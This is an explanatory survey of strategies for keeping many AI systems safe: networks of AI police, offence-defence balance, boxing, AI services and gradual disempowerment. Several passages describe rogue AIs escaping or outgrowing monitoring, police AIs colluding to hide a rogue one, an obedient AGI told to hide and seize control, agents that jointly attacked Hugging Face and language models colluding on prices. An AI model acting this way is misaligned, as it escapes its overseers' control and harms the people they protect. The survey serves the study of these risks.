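Turchin and colleagues compare the net of AIs to the body's immune system, which has several layers of defence against cancerous cells. The AIs would watch one another, and some would act as police. The police would look for systems that were secretly improving themselves and control the easiest routes to more power, such as buying hardware or taking over the internet, so that a rogue AI could grow only slowly. If an AI left the net anyway, the others would together remain more capable than it for a while, and they would have to stop it in that time.

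If the rogue AI started with 1% of the net's combined capability and doubled its own every month, while the net's doubled every six months, it would catch up after about eight months. If it started with 10%, it would catch up after about four. Adding up capability like this probably overstates the net's strength, because a hundred average chess players can't beat a grandmaster by pooling their efforts.

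The AIs would also have to cooperate. Turchin and colleagues hope for a "Multipolar Singleton", in which AIs with different values negotiate and trade so successfully that the world acts as one. Each AI would have to gain from cooperation, and they would all need a peaceful way to settle disputes. Having AIs with different goals would protect against a mistake in any one of them, but it would also make it more likely that some had goals harmful to people. Turchin and colleagues think even very ambitious AIs might avoid war by expanding into space in different directions, but this would do little to protect people on Earth, where all the AIs would start. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether this arrangement would last, collapse into war or end in the rule of a single AI.

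The police could do their work only if they could see what was going on. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe several ways to watch for dangerous activity. A government can watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Citizens can also watch the authorities, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. Peterson and colleagues prefer a decentralised network of automated agents that shows people only information that meets criteria agreed in advance, though they admit this would be difficult to build.

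Their network would also hold an effective monopoly of force and use it at once against any watcher that malfunctioned. To earn public trust, its designers would publish the plans, and all countries would switch it on at the same time. Such a network would be close to an AI Nanny made of many parts, so people would again need a way to correct it if its rules were wrong.

A rogue AI that could hack the police could turn them against everyone else. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat secure computing as a precondition for this approach. They say programmers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that replacing a software ecosystem worth trillions of dollars is very hard. They doubt a disaster would lead to its replacement, because frightened organisations would probably put more effort into familiar methods that don't work.

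The police AIs should also have different weaknesses. If ten of them each independently had a 10% chance of missing a rogue AI, all ten would miss it only once in ten billion cases. But if 5% of rogue AIs could exploit a flaw that all ten shared, at least 5% would get past. Shared flaws are a realistic worry if the police AIs are copies of a few models, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face together.

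### Openness

One way to create a net of AIs is to have AI teams share their ideas, data and results. Turchin and colleagues name Elon Musk as the best-known supporter of this approach. Sharing would keep any team from getting far ahead, so several would probably reach self-improving AI at about the same time and balance one another. Teams outside the group would miss some of the benefits and fall behind. A team that suddenly stopped sharing would also attract attention. Turchin and colleagues give the example of German scientists who stopped publishing articles about uranium in 1939, which hinted that they were working on a bomb.

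However, these advantages conflict. If the group publishes everything, outsiders lose nothing by not joining, and a rogue project gets the same research as the police. If the group shares only among its members, it keeps its advantage over outsiders but is no longer open to the world. A member could also take everyone else's results while hiding its own.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thinks openness is mostly good in the short and medium term, because more people benefit from the technology. He worries about the period just before very advanced AI arrives. If developers share their science and code then, the leading developer will have a smaller lead and may no longer be able to use safety methods that cause a delay. Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals, because sharing these helps other developers without necessarily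 making their AIs more powerful.

A net of AIs also needs enough independent teams to build them. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues estimated that there were roughly a hundred AI teams, with about ten large companies doing most of the research. They thought this was already enough for several AIs to take off together, since inventions often arrive almost simultaneously. For example, the first two patent applications for the telephone reached the patent office within three hours of each other. More teams would make the balance between AIs more even, but would also make it more likely that one team is careless.

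Turchin and colleagues also recognise that a rogue AI might kill everyone with a quick local action, such as releasing an engineered virus, even if the rest of the net was much more intelligent. They hope that close mutual control would prevent this or contain the damage. Whether such control could do either depends on the offence-defence balance.

### How the balance changes with investment

People use the term "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including the cost of an attack, the damage it does and the temptation to attack first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, because the aim either way is to move the balance towards defence.

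Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that in some kinds of conflict, when both sides invest more, the extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. For example, a wall along half a country's border protects it little, because the enemy can go round it. If both sides double their spending and the wall covers the whole border, the defender gains much more than the attacker.

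Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

S = A × (N − D) / N

If both sides find the same number of flaws, S is highest when each finds half of them, and it falls to zero when the defender finds them all. The table compares this with missile defence, where Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a different pattern. The table assumes 100 software flaws and an 80% chance that each defensive missile destroys its target.

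| Investment by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

The number of flaws is finite, so the defender can eventually find nearly all of them. A warship can't surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, partly because they would interfere with one another. The same fraction of attacking missiles always gets through, so more of them hit the ship as both sides fire more.

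Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern seen in software. The defender wins at any point it fully covers, and with enough investment it can cover every point. With less investment, it leaves gaps that the attacker can find. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point. AI could make flaws so easy to find that defenders can cover every point, although attackers might benefit first. It would also help the defender if AI tools tend to find the same flaws for everyone.

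The model assumes nobody adds new flaws during the contest. But programmers keep writing new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The result also depends on defenders making the investment, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. Large technology firms will pay for the best protection, and some of it reaches their customers. But many organisations also run their own unusual software, which they have to protect themselves. If an attacker found 90 of the 100 flaws in such a system and its owner found only 10, the attacker could use 81.

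### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies can try to move the balance towards defence by letting defenders use a new model first. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with GPT-6 Astra. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows why it could matter who gets the model first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side can find 20 with its old tools, and a new AI would let either side find 80.

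| Who has the new AI | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 |
| Only the attacker | 64 |
| Only the defender | 4 |
| Both | 16 |

If the defender gets the AI first, the number of dangerous flaws falls from 16 to 4. It returns to 16 when the attacker gets the same AI, unless the defender has repaired more flaws in the meantime. For example, a defender who had repaired 95 flaws by then would leave the attacker with 4.

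Finding a flaw protects nobody until the owner repairs it. If the defender found 80 flaws but owners had repaired only half of them when the attacker got the AI, the attacker could use 48. The four months that Anthropic held Mythos back may be plenty for a browser company that can update its product automatically, but very little for a hospital with old equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. The best measure of early access is how many computers have the repair when others gain a similar capability, rather than how many flaws the AI finds. Defenders have until open-weight models catch up, or less time if a competing closed model catches up sooner or someone steals the AI.

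Early access also favours the organisations a company chooses. If the largest firms receive the model and small ones don't, the firms that already have the best defences improve most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that tools for finding software flaws may also help malicious users exploit them, so a leak from the defenders could do more harm than a later public release.

### Why biology is harder to defend

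A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers. Protection against a new disease takes much longer because scientists have to identify the pathogen, develop and test a vaccine, manufacture it, and persuade people to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency approval about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast. If cases double every five days, ten infections become about 41,000 in two months.

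More capable AI may not close this gap. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein-prediction AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. A lead in AI is less useful when attacking is fundamentally easier than defending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

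Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why biology could differ from software. An attacker may be able to choose among a huge number of pathogens, so defenders can't prepare a vaccine against each one. But some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Clean indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, so they come closer to covering every point of attack.

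Biological weapons are also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. According to Peterson and colleagues, satellites can help detect nuclear weapons programmes, but a biological weapon might need only a small laboratory and a few people. They think detecting such work would take monitoring comparable to that of a pervasive surveillance state.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would happen if defence failed altogether. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they greatly change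 how the world is run. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

The present world has three features that make it vulnerable. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out serious crimes. There is no dependable way to solve global problems that need cooperation. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

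Bostrom shows that the outcome depends heavily on how much damage each attacker can do. If five people with some training could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead release a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years, because a single success would be enough.

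He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. If AI police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but perhaps not eight engineered pandemics.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to devastate the world would reduce this type of risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so he treats one, ten, a hundred and so on as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the risk falls by 10% if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude and by 5% if it spans six.

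A general solution would therefore need much better preventive policing. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, an AI looks for suspicious activity, and human officers decide whether to intervene. If this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. Policing individuals would not stop a government that wanted to attack, so Bostrom's solution also includes much stronger global governance. He deliberately says little about the dangers of either measure and leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

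Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls an easy, cheap way for a small group to cause a global catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He notes that whether something counts as one depends partly on preparation, since a virus that would devastate one population may barely affect another that is already immune. But some recipes might be almost impossible to defend against however well people prepare, and the only protection would then be to avoid the research that leads to them. Nielsen expects people to discover recipes for ruin one day under present institutions, and thinks superintelligence would probably bring that day forward, though he admits he can't fully argue for this opinion.

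### Preparing society first

Bostrom more modestly proposes developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, or at least sooner after them. He would speed up work on detecting outbreaks and secret weapons programmes, and slow down work that makes weapons easier to build. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own machines for making it.

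Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, built a broader programme on a similar idea in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), which he calls d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration. People would put more effort into technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, protection against disease and better ways to judge information, rather than slow technology in general. He also prefers defences that don't give a central authority more power. The approach suits a net of AIs, but it doesn't help against a recipe for ruin that has no defence. Someone also has to pay for protections such as cleaner air, which benefit many people besides the buyer.

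Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling what AI can do will become harder as more developers become able to build a given system, so society should prepare for its capabilities to spread. They distinguish between measures that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it when it happens, and those that remedy the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, a company could refuse the attacker access to its AI, the hospital could repair its software, and staff could practise working from paper records. Remedies help only if people survive to apply them, so they offer little protection against extinction.

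### Obedient AIs in opposed hands

Even if all these defences succeed against rogue AIs, people could still be in danger from one another. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd supposes that researchers learn to make AGIs that follow their owners' orders. He thinks developers will prefer obedient AGIs to ones that serve humanity's values, because people in charge like power and obedience is probably easier to achieve. If nobody stops AGI from spreading, more and more people will own one that can improve itself.

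Herd fears that one owner will eventually tell an AGI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and take over. Better network security wouldn't prevent this, since the AGI could work underground or far from Earth until it had a weapon nobody could stop. The first to attack would probably win, so the owners would be in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the others do. They would play only once, so nobody could punish an attacker later. Herd expects decent owners to hesitate longest, which would give the most ruthless the advantage.

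One reader objected that if the first attack can win so decisively, a well-meaning owner could use the same power earlier to prevent all other AGIs. Herd agreed that the capabilities are the same, but replied that such an act might be so bloody that good people would keep putting it off, and somebody worse might act first. After the discussion, he came to expect the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky.

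Herd thinks the world might survive for a time if a handful of governments controlled all such AIs, much as nine states now have nuclear weapons. If each owner had an independent 0.5% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 39% over twenty years with five owners, and the same in the first year with a hundred. The 0.5% is a guess, but the calculation shows why Herd wants few owners and doesn't expect even a small group to stay safe indefinitely. He hopes the owners would agree to a moratorium, enforce it with their AIs and share the benefits widely.

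Governments and large companies might use stronger AIs to contain individuals' AIs, as one critic of Soares expected, especially if intelligence alone isn't enough to take over the world. But Pilz and colleagues warn that their advantage may disappear in a field where performance reaches a ceiling, because weaker AIs can become almost as good. Relying on governments also assumes they won't attack, and in Herd's more stable scenario they would own the strongest AIs.

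### Safe AIs that fail together

AIs can also cause harm together without anyone ordering an attack. Lewis Hammond and colleagues classify these failures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | AIs with compatible goals fail to work together | Two rescue drones each leave the same victim to the other |
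| Conflict | AIs with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for both | Two military AIs escalate a border incident |
| Collusion | AIs cooperate when people need them to compete or check one another | A police AI helps to hide a rogue AI |

Collusion is especially dangerous for a net of AIs because the net depends on its members reporting one another. Better cooperation between AIs could therefore make the net less prone to war but worse at policing its members. Hammond and colleagues also describe conditions that make failures more likely, such as AIs having different information or being unable to make credible promises.

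Some experiments have tested groups of AI agents in situations where these failures can occur. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five agents share a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents chose how much to catch and then discussed the results, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills, but if each takes 12, it is empty in the third month. In this and similar situations, groups of all but the most powerful models failed to make the resource last, and even the best group succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was important for success, and asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way improved the results.

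Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether cooperation develops over time in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents could give resources to one another, and each recipient received twice what the donor gave up. After each generation, the most successful half survived, and new agents could learn from the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. So agents that behave acceptably on their own can form groups that differ greatly in how much they cooperate.

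In another experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. Nobody told the models to collude, but they arrived at prices above the competitive level. Each model earned more for its owner, as instructed, while customers would have paid higher prices.

All three experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their success and failure rates are out of date. The experiments also used small, artificial games. Newer agents may cooperate better, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can cooperate on something their developer never wanted.

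### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose control of their future without a war or a rogue AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs did most of this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

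Each loss could lead to others. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People would then find it harder to restore their position by voting. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction.

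Obedient AIs could help people notice the danger and organise against it. However, a company that kept people in important jobs might lose customers to one that didn't, even if the owners of both would have preferred to keep them. Bostrom describes a similar vulnerability, in which many people each gain from a slightly harmful action and together devastate civilisation. He guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the population. If people became twice as altruistic, it would take a gain of 2% to tempt as many, but a larger gain would still lead to disaster.

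AI police would not solve this problem, because none of the AIs would be breaking any rules. People would have to change the rules while governments still depended on their citizens, for instance by spreading the ownership of AI companies or reserving some decisions for humans.

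## Checking whether a local solution scales safely

Treaties, force, a dominant AI and a net of AIs are ways of dealing with other people's AIs. A developer choosing how to make its own AI safe therefore has to ask which of these its method would need and whether the combination would be safe. Turchin and colleagues recommend this check but don't explain how to do it. The six questions below were put together for this reference.

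1. By what route would the method spread? Developers might copy it, buy it, or use it only when a law, a treaty or a dominant power forces them to, depending largely on the price of safety.
2. Does it still work for a careless or hostile user? The inventor is probably more careful than many of the people who adopt the method later.
3. Does it still work when there are many copies? A failure rate that people can tolerate in one AI may be far too high for a million.
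4. Can outsiders confirm that a developer uses it? Competitors and governments can't rely on a promise they have no way to check.
5. What happens while only some developers have it? Rivals may overtake or attack the first users before the method spreads.
6. Who gains power? A method can prevent accidents and still help its owner to dominate everyone else.

A bad answer doesn't rule a method out, but planners then have to fill the gap with something else.

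### Boxing in full

Boxing an AGI and having employees check everything it produces would spread slowly, because it makes the AI less useful, and increasingly so as the AI improves. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only one of its steps gets faster. If the AI spends an hour on a design and an employee spends an hour checking it, making the AI 100 times faster still leaves the company needing just over an hour per design, while a rival that skips the check needs 36 seconds. Few developers would accept this delay voluntarily, so boxing needs a law or a treaty.

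A careless owner can weaken an AI's confinement without changing the computers. Gwern notes that people check an AI's answers less as they come to trust it, and that even someone who checks can miss a dangerous answer. A hostile owner is a worse problem, because a perfectly sealed AI could still design a weapon for the person questioning it.

The chance of a leak also grows with the number of boxes. If each box had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking each year, a single box would probably hold for centuries, but a thousand boxes would have a 63% chance of at least one leak in the first year. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, predicts that competitive AI capabilities "will not be boxed". He points out that an AI architecture is software, which people can train and run any number of times for different purposes.

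Inspectors could look for network cables, but they might miss a hidden connection or a second copy of the AI elsewhere. Even the owner may not know that a box is open, as the faulty test environment at Irregular showed.

As long as only some developers use boxes, the others work faster, and the first very powerful AI is likely to be unboxed. A boxed AI could advise people on how to stop the unboxed AI but could not act against it directly. The people allowed to question the boxed AI would gain power from having an adviser that nobody else could consult. A treaty would also give power to the inspectors.

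Boxing is therefore most useful for short periods, such as when a developer is testing a new model before deciding whether to release it. Using it worldwide would require a treaty with intrusive inspections, and would still require another way to prevent misuse.

### The other six methods

Turchin and colleagues expect developers to welcome a proven method of aligning an AI with their intentions, because it would protect them from their own AI and save them the work of inventing one. But the method would work equally well for a developer with a "dangerous, egoistic goal".

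Turchin and colleagues think that five other local approaches would scale more safely. The best developed is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Drexler's name for a large set of AI systems that each do a bounded task and together can do anything an AGI could. One of these services develops new ones, so AI technology can improve quickly without any single AI rewriting itself. A translation system could know more history and physics than any human translator and still only translate. Developers can restrict the information each system receives, control what it remembers, and have independent systems check its work.

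The second approach uses uploads or simpler models of the human mind. Turchin and colleagues argue that an AI built around a person avoids the usual alignment problem, because there is only one mind instead of a person and a machine whose goals have to match. Everyone else's safety then depends on that person's ethics. They also describe other ways to include people in AI, such as raising human intelligence by genetic modification. If AI develops over years, countries might gradually become "AI-states" that keep most of their laws, people and territory.

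In a self-improving organisation, people and AIs work together to improve both the AI and the organisation itself. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues considered Google the leader among such organisations. They thought a mild superintelligence would most plausibly come from several of them speeding up gradually. They also include in this category Christiano's idea of splitting a hard problem into smaller ones that people and AI assistants can solve.

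Turchin and colleagues also propose selling ready-made AIs with limited abilities and built-in safety measures. These "robotic brains" would be sold as hardware or over the internet, so cheaply that few people would need to build their own. Finally, specialists could offer safety as a service, adapting a method to each customer's AI and training the customer's staff. Turchin and colleagues compare this to the antivirus industry and expect it to reach more developers than a published paper would.

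The table applies the six questions to all seven methods. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Method | Route | Careless or hostile users | Many copies | Outside checks | While only some have it | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Law or treaty | Relies on the owner's discipline; allows misuse | More boxes, more leaks | Possible, but hidden links are easy to miss | Unboxed rivals get ahead | People allowed to question the AI |
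| Alignment with a developer's intentions | Publication, hiring or sale | Helps careless users; obeys hostile ones | Shared flaws; owners may come into conflict | Tests may miss hidden loyalties | A leader may seek dominance | The developer |
| AI services | Sale | Hostile users can combine services | Safer if the systems differ | Good for separate parts, harder for the whole | Rivals may prefer freer agents | Owners of the best development tools |
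| Uploads or human-mind models | None yet for uploads | Depends on the person copied | Copies share one person's faults | Hard to judge a mind's character | Other AI probably arrives first | The person copied and the computers' owner |
| Self-improving organisations | Imitation | Depends on leaders and staff | More organisations may race | Auditors need lasting access | Leaders may increase their lead | The organisation's leaders |
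| Pre-built limited AIs | Cheap sale | Good only if users can't remove the limits | Shared flaws | Good if the seller runs them | People who want more power build their own | The seller |
| Safety as a service | Sale, or a legal duty to buy | Helps careless users; hostile ones can refuse or misuse it | Shared flaws, but also shared repairs | The seller can confirm who uses it | Non-customers stay dangerous | The seller |

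### How good are the paper's choices?

Most of the five preferred approaches would spread more easily than boxing, because people would find them useful. They do less well against hostile users, and several give a lot of power to one seller or organisation.

Turchin and colleagues suggest using AI services, human-mind models and pre-built AIs as a basis for AI police. The safety of these systems would not protect the world by itself. The net of AIs built from them would still need the right to monitor everyone's computers and the strength to stop an attack.

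Uploads are the weakest choice because nobody can make one yet, as Turchin and colleagues acknowledge. If another kind of AGI comes first, uploads may arrive too late to police it. Simplified models of human minds might be ready earlier, but there is less reason to expect human values from a model that is less like a real person.

Self-improving organisations look less reassuring now that AI increasingly helps build its successors. The people in an organisation also provide only limited protection, since an early warning inside OpenAI did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

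Pre-built AIs reduce the demand for other AIs only among people whose needs they meet. A government that wants military superiority will not be satisfied with a limited AI that its rivals can buy too. The seller would also have to keep the model on its own computers, because a buyer with the trained parameters could try to remove the limits.

The comparison with antivirus software is similarly limited. An antivirus company can study the first infected computers and send a repair to everyone else. A safety company could do the same after a minor failure, but not after one that killed all its customers. Even so, safety as a service and pre-built AIs run by the seller seem the most promising of the five, because one company can update and monitor many systems. Both would need a law requiring unwilling developers to use them, and some way to restrain the seller.

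### Whether tools remain tools

AI services are safest if people are content with systems that do bounded tasks, but Gwern doubts they will be. In Gwern's argument, a tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, while an agent AI acts by itself. Agents have an economic advantage because customers want results more than advice. A traveller, for example, cares more about arriving than about getting directions.

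Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to use other software. It can also refrain from acting when action doesn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, assuming it has had enough experience to learn when not to act. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may delay the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

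*Tools want to become agents* adds a weaker argument. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work.

Drexler's proposal partly survives these arguments, because his services can include agents with bounded tasks. He denies that anyone has a compelling practical reason to build a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, since stable, separate systems could provide the same abilities. He also thinks leaders have little reason to give up strategic decisions, where speed matters less than in trading or combat and people have time to evaluate advice. But he concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build AGI unless someone prevents it, partly because many want to.

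By 2026, AI development matched some of this picture. Companies trained models in one process and sold access to them in another, as Drexler had described. AI improved through the work of whole organisations using many AI tools, rather than through a single machine rewriting itself in isolation. Reviewing *Reframing Superintelligence* after four years, Drexler judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models differed from anything he had anticipated.

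*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says that *Reframing Superintelligence* paid too little attention to foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The critique's author had pictured a separate model trained from scratch for each task, though Drexler may not have intended this. The difference matters for safety because the services are supposed to check one another, and services adapted from one model may share its flaws.

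General-purpose agents are stronger evidence against Drexler. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI companies are trying to make models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. OpenAI had given each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face a bounded task. Drexler had warned that linked services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour. His safer alternative was to build and train a system for its bounded task, rather than give a general agent a bounded instruction. Companies have often chosen the general agent, so his model is better as a description of a safer path than as a prediction of what people will do.

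### When the AI no longer needs people

Putting humans inside an AI system protects them only while the system depends on them. Turchin and colleagues borrow Bostrom's problem of a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside such a system and no longer depends on its human members.

Gwern's account of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, shows how this could happen. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even trivial ones such as clicking on the wrong square, and people's remaining role was mainly to prepare openings.

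Keeping people in every decision might also make a company slower and less successful. The comparison with chess is imperfect because chess has a fixed goal, while people in a company or a government also decide what to aim for. An AI can be better at achieving goals without having the right ones. But competitors that care only about profit or military strength may not wait for people to discuss which goals are right.

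Turchin and colleagues conclude that any system with humans inside it would need AI police to prevent the second transition. Uploads face the same problem, since a group of them could remain human in character only if "for some unknown reason" it did not develop into something more effective and less human, and an unknown reason can't be relied on for safety.

### Can local safety make things worse?

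A safety method might also encourage developers to build more powerful AIs. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that under certain assumptions this effect makes safety measures dangerous. They offer the argument as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

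1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

People should therefore not provide the safety measures. Suppose an AI could do one unit of damage now and its capacity for damage doubles every year. A failure after two years would do 4 units of damage, but if the measures delayed it by three more years, it would do 32. If the measures also had a chance p of preventing the failure for good, the expected damage would be 32 × (1 − p). They would be worthwhile only if this were less than 4, which requires p to be above 87.5%.

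Of the three kinds of response that Cappelen and colleagues consider, the optimistic one denies that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The reply is that every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes very fine control, whereas damage can happen at random. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough to cause failure.

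A second response is mitigation, which means limiting the damage of a failure, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues support ordinary measures, such as medicines against a virus released by an AI, but doubt that any mitigation could be good enough for an AI able to end civilisation. Mitigation might also make the date of failure more variable. If damage grows steeply over time, late failures would then add more harm than early ones avoid. The paper accepts that measures that both prevent and soften a fall, such as handles fixed to the cliff, could be worth having even if the climber went higher.

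The remaining response, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to consider total harm instead of the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right, but reply that a final AI disaster isn't certain in the way the later attacks are, and that preventing small accidents could bring it closer by attracting more money to AI. Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious failure, or that AI's benefits will outweigh the disasters. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to each later climb, and that nobody can be confident about the benefits.

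Much of the argument depends on the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so developers can learn from an incident like that without having failed in this sense. A safety measure is most worrying when it hides such minor faults while the AI becomes more powerful.

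The argument also applies only to measures that let AI become more powerful before it fails. A cap on training compute limits that power, so the same premises support it. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences. The argument therefore supports combining local safety with a limit on capability. It is a poor reason to give up local safety, because a developer that did so might fail early while its rivals kept building more powerful AI.

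In *The Three Filters*, Amadori makes a related but more sweeping claim, that all alignment work also makes AI more capable. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. This method made the first version of ChatGPT possible, and Amadori thinks it improved AI's capabilities more than its safety. Amadori argues that this happens because developers can measure capability automatically, while judging safety takes slow human work, and expects the same from interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The example is a good one, but it doesn't show that the claim holds for *all* alignment work. A test that reveals a dangerous fault can persuade a developer to hold a model back, which limits the power available to users.

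### Solving alignment once, or for good

People who say that a method "solves alignment" may mean very different things. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from two goals. One is safety, which he defines narrowly as avoiding a world in which AIs that act against their makers' intentions hold most of the power. The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligence. He then distinguishes three ways to avoid failure:

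- People avoid the problem if they don't build superintelligent agents at all.
- They handle it if they build such agents and remain safe, but can't safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. They might, for example, use them only for mathematics or in very restrictive conditions.
- They solve it if they build such agents, remain safe and can use those abilities.

Boxing is therefore usually a way of handling the problem, while successful alignment could solve it. AI services and uploads could avoid the problem and still provide many of the benefits, as long as the services did not include superintelligent agents. Carlsmith considers safety without the main benefits a "costly non-failure", which people should accept if necessary.

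Even a solution in this sense may not last. Carlsmith describes several stricter standards, including safety for the most powerful AIs possible, safety that can compete with extremely reckless developers, and permanent safety. His own definition doesn't guarantee safety for the next few decades. One developer could solve the problem when a dangerous AI was already loose, or when reckless rivals were too powerful for it to stop.

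He prefers the weaker definition because a developer that met it would have a safe, superintelligent AI to help with what comes next. The AI could help design its successor, improve cooperation between governments or warn that no one knows how to go further safely. He thinks trying to secure the whole future now would mean seeking too much control over it.

This is a reasonable aim for one team, but each new generation of AI could bring the problem back. If people had a 95% chance of making each generation safe, and the risks were independent, the chance of making ten generations in a row safe would be about 60%. Safe AIs might improve the odds for each new generation, or advise people to stop. That advice would protect the world only if other developers followed it too.

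### Amadori's three filters

Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, tests whole survival plans instead of single safety methods. A plan has to prevent three disasters: a war between nuclear powers, a misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a "nightmare singleton", in which a person, group or AI gains permanent control and uses it terribly.

The pressure to win connects the three dangers. Amadori expects a great power that is losing the race to attack before its rival finishes. Developers will make AI only as safe as customers require, and customers will tolerate rare faults that could be catastrophic in a much more powerful AI. If a careful company still succeeds, its own government, a foreign one or a manipulative leader will take over the project. A plan that relies on a responsible company leading the race therefore fails even if the company's alignment method works.

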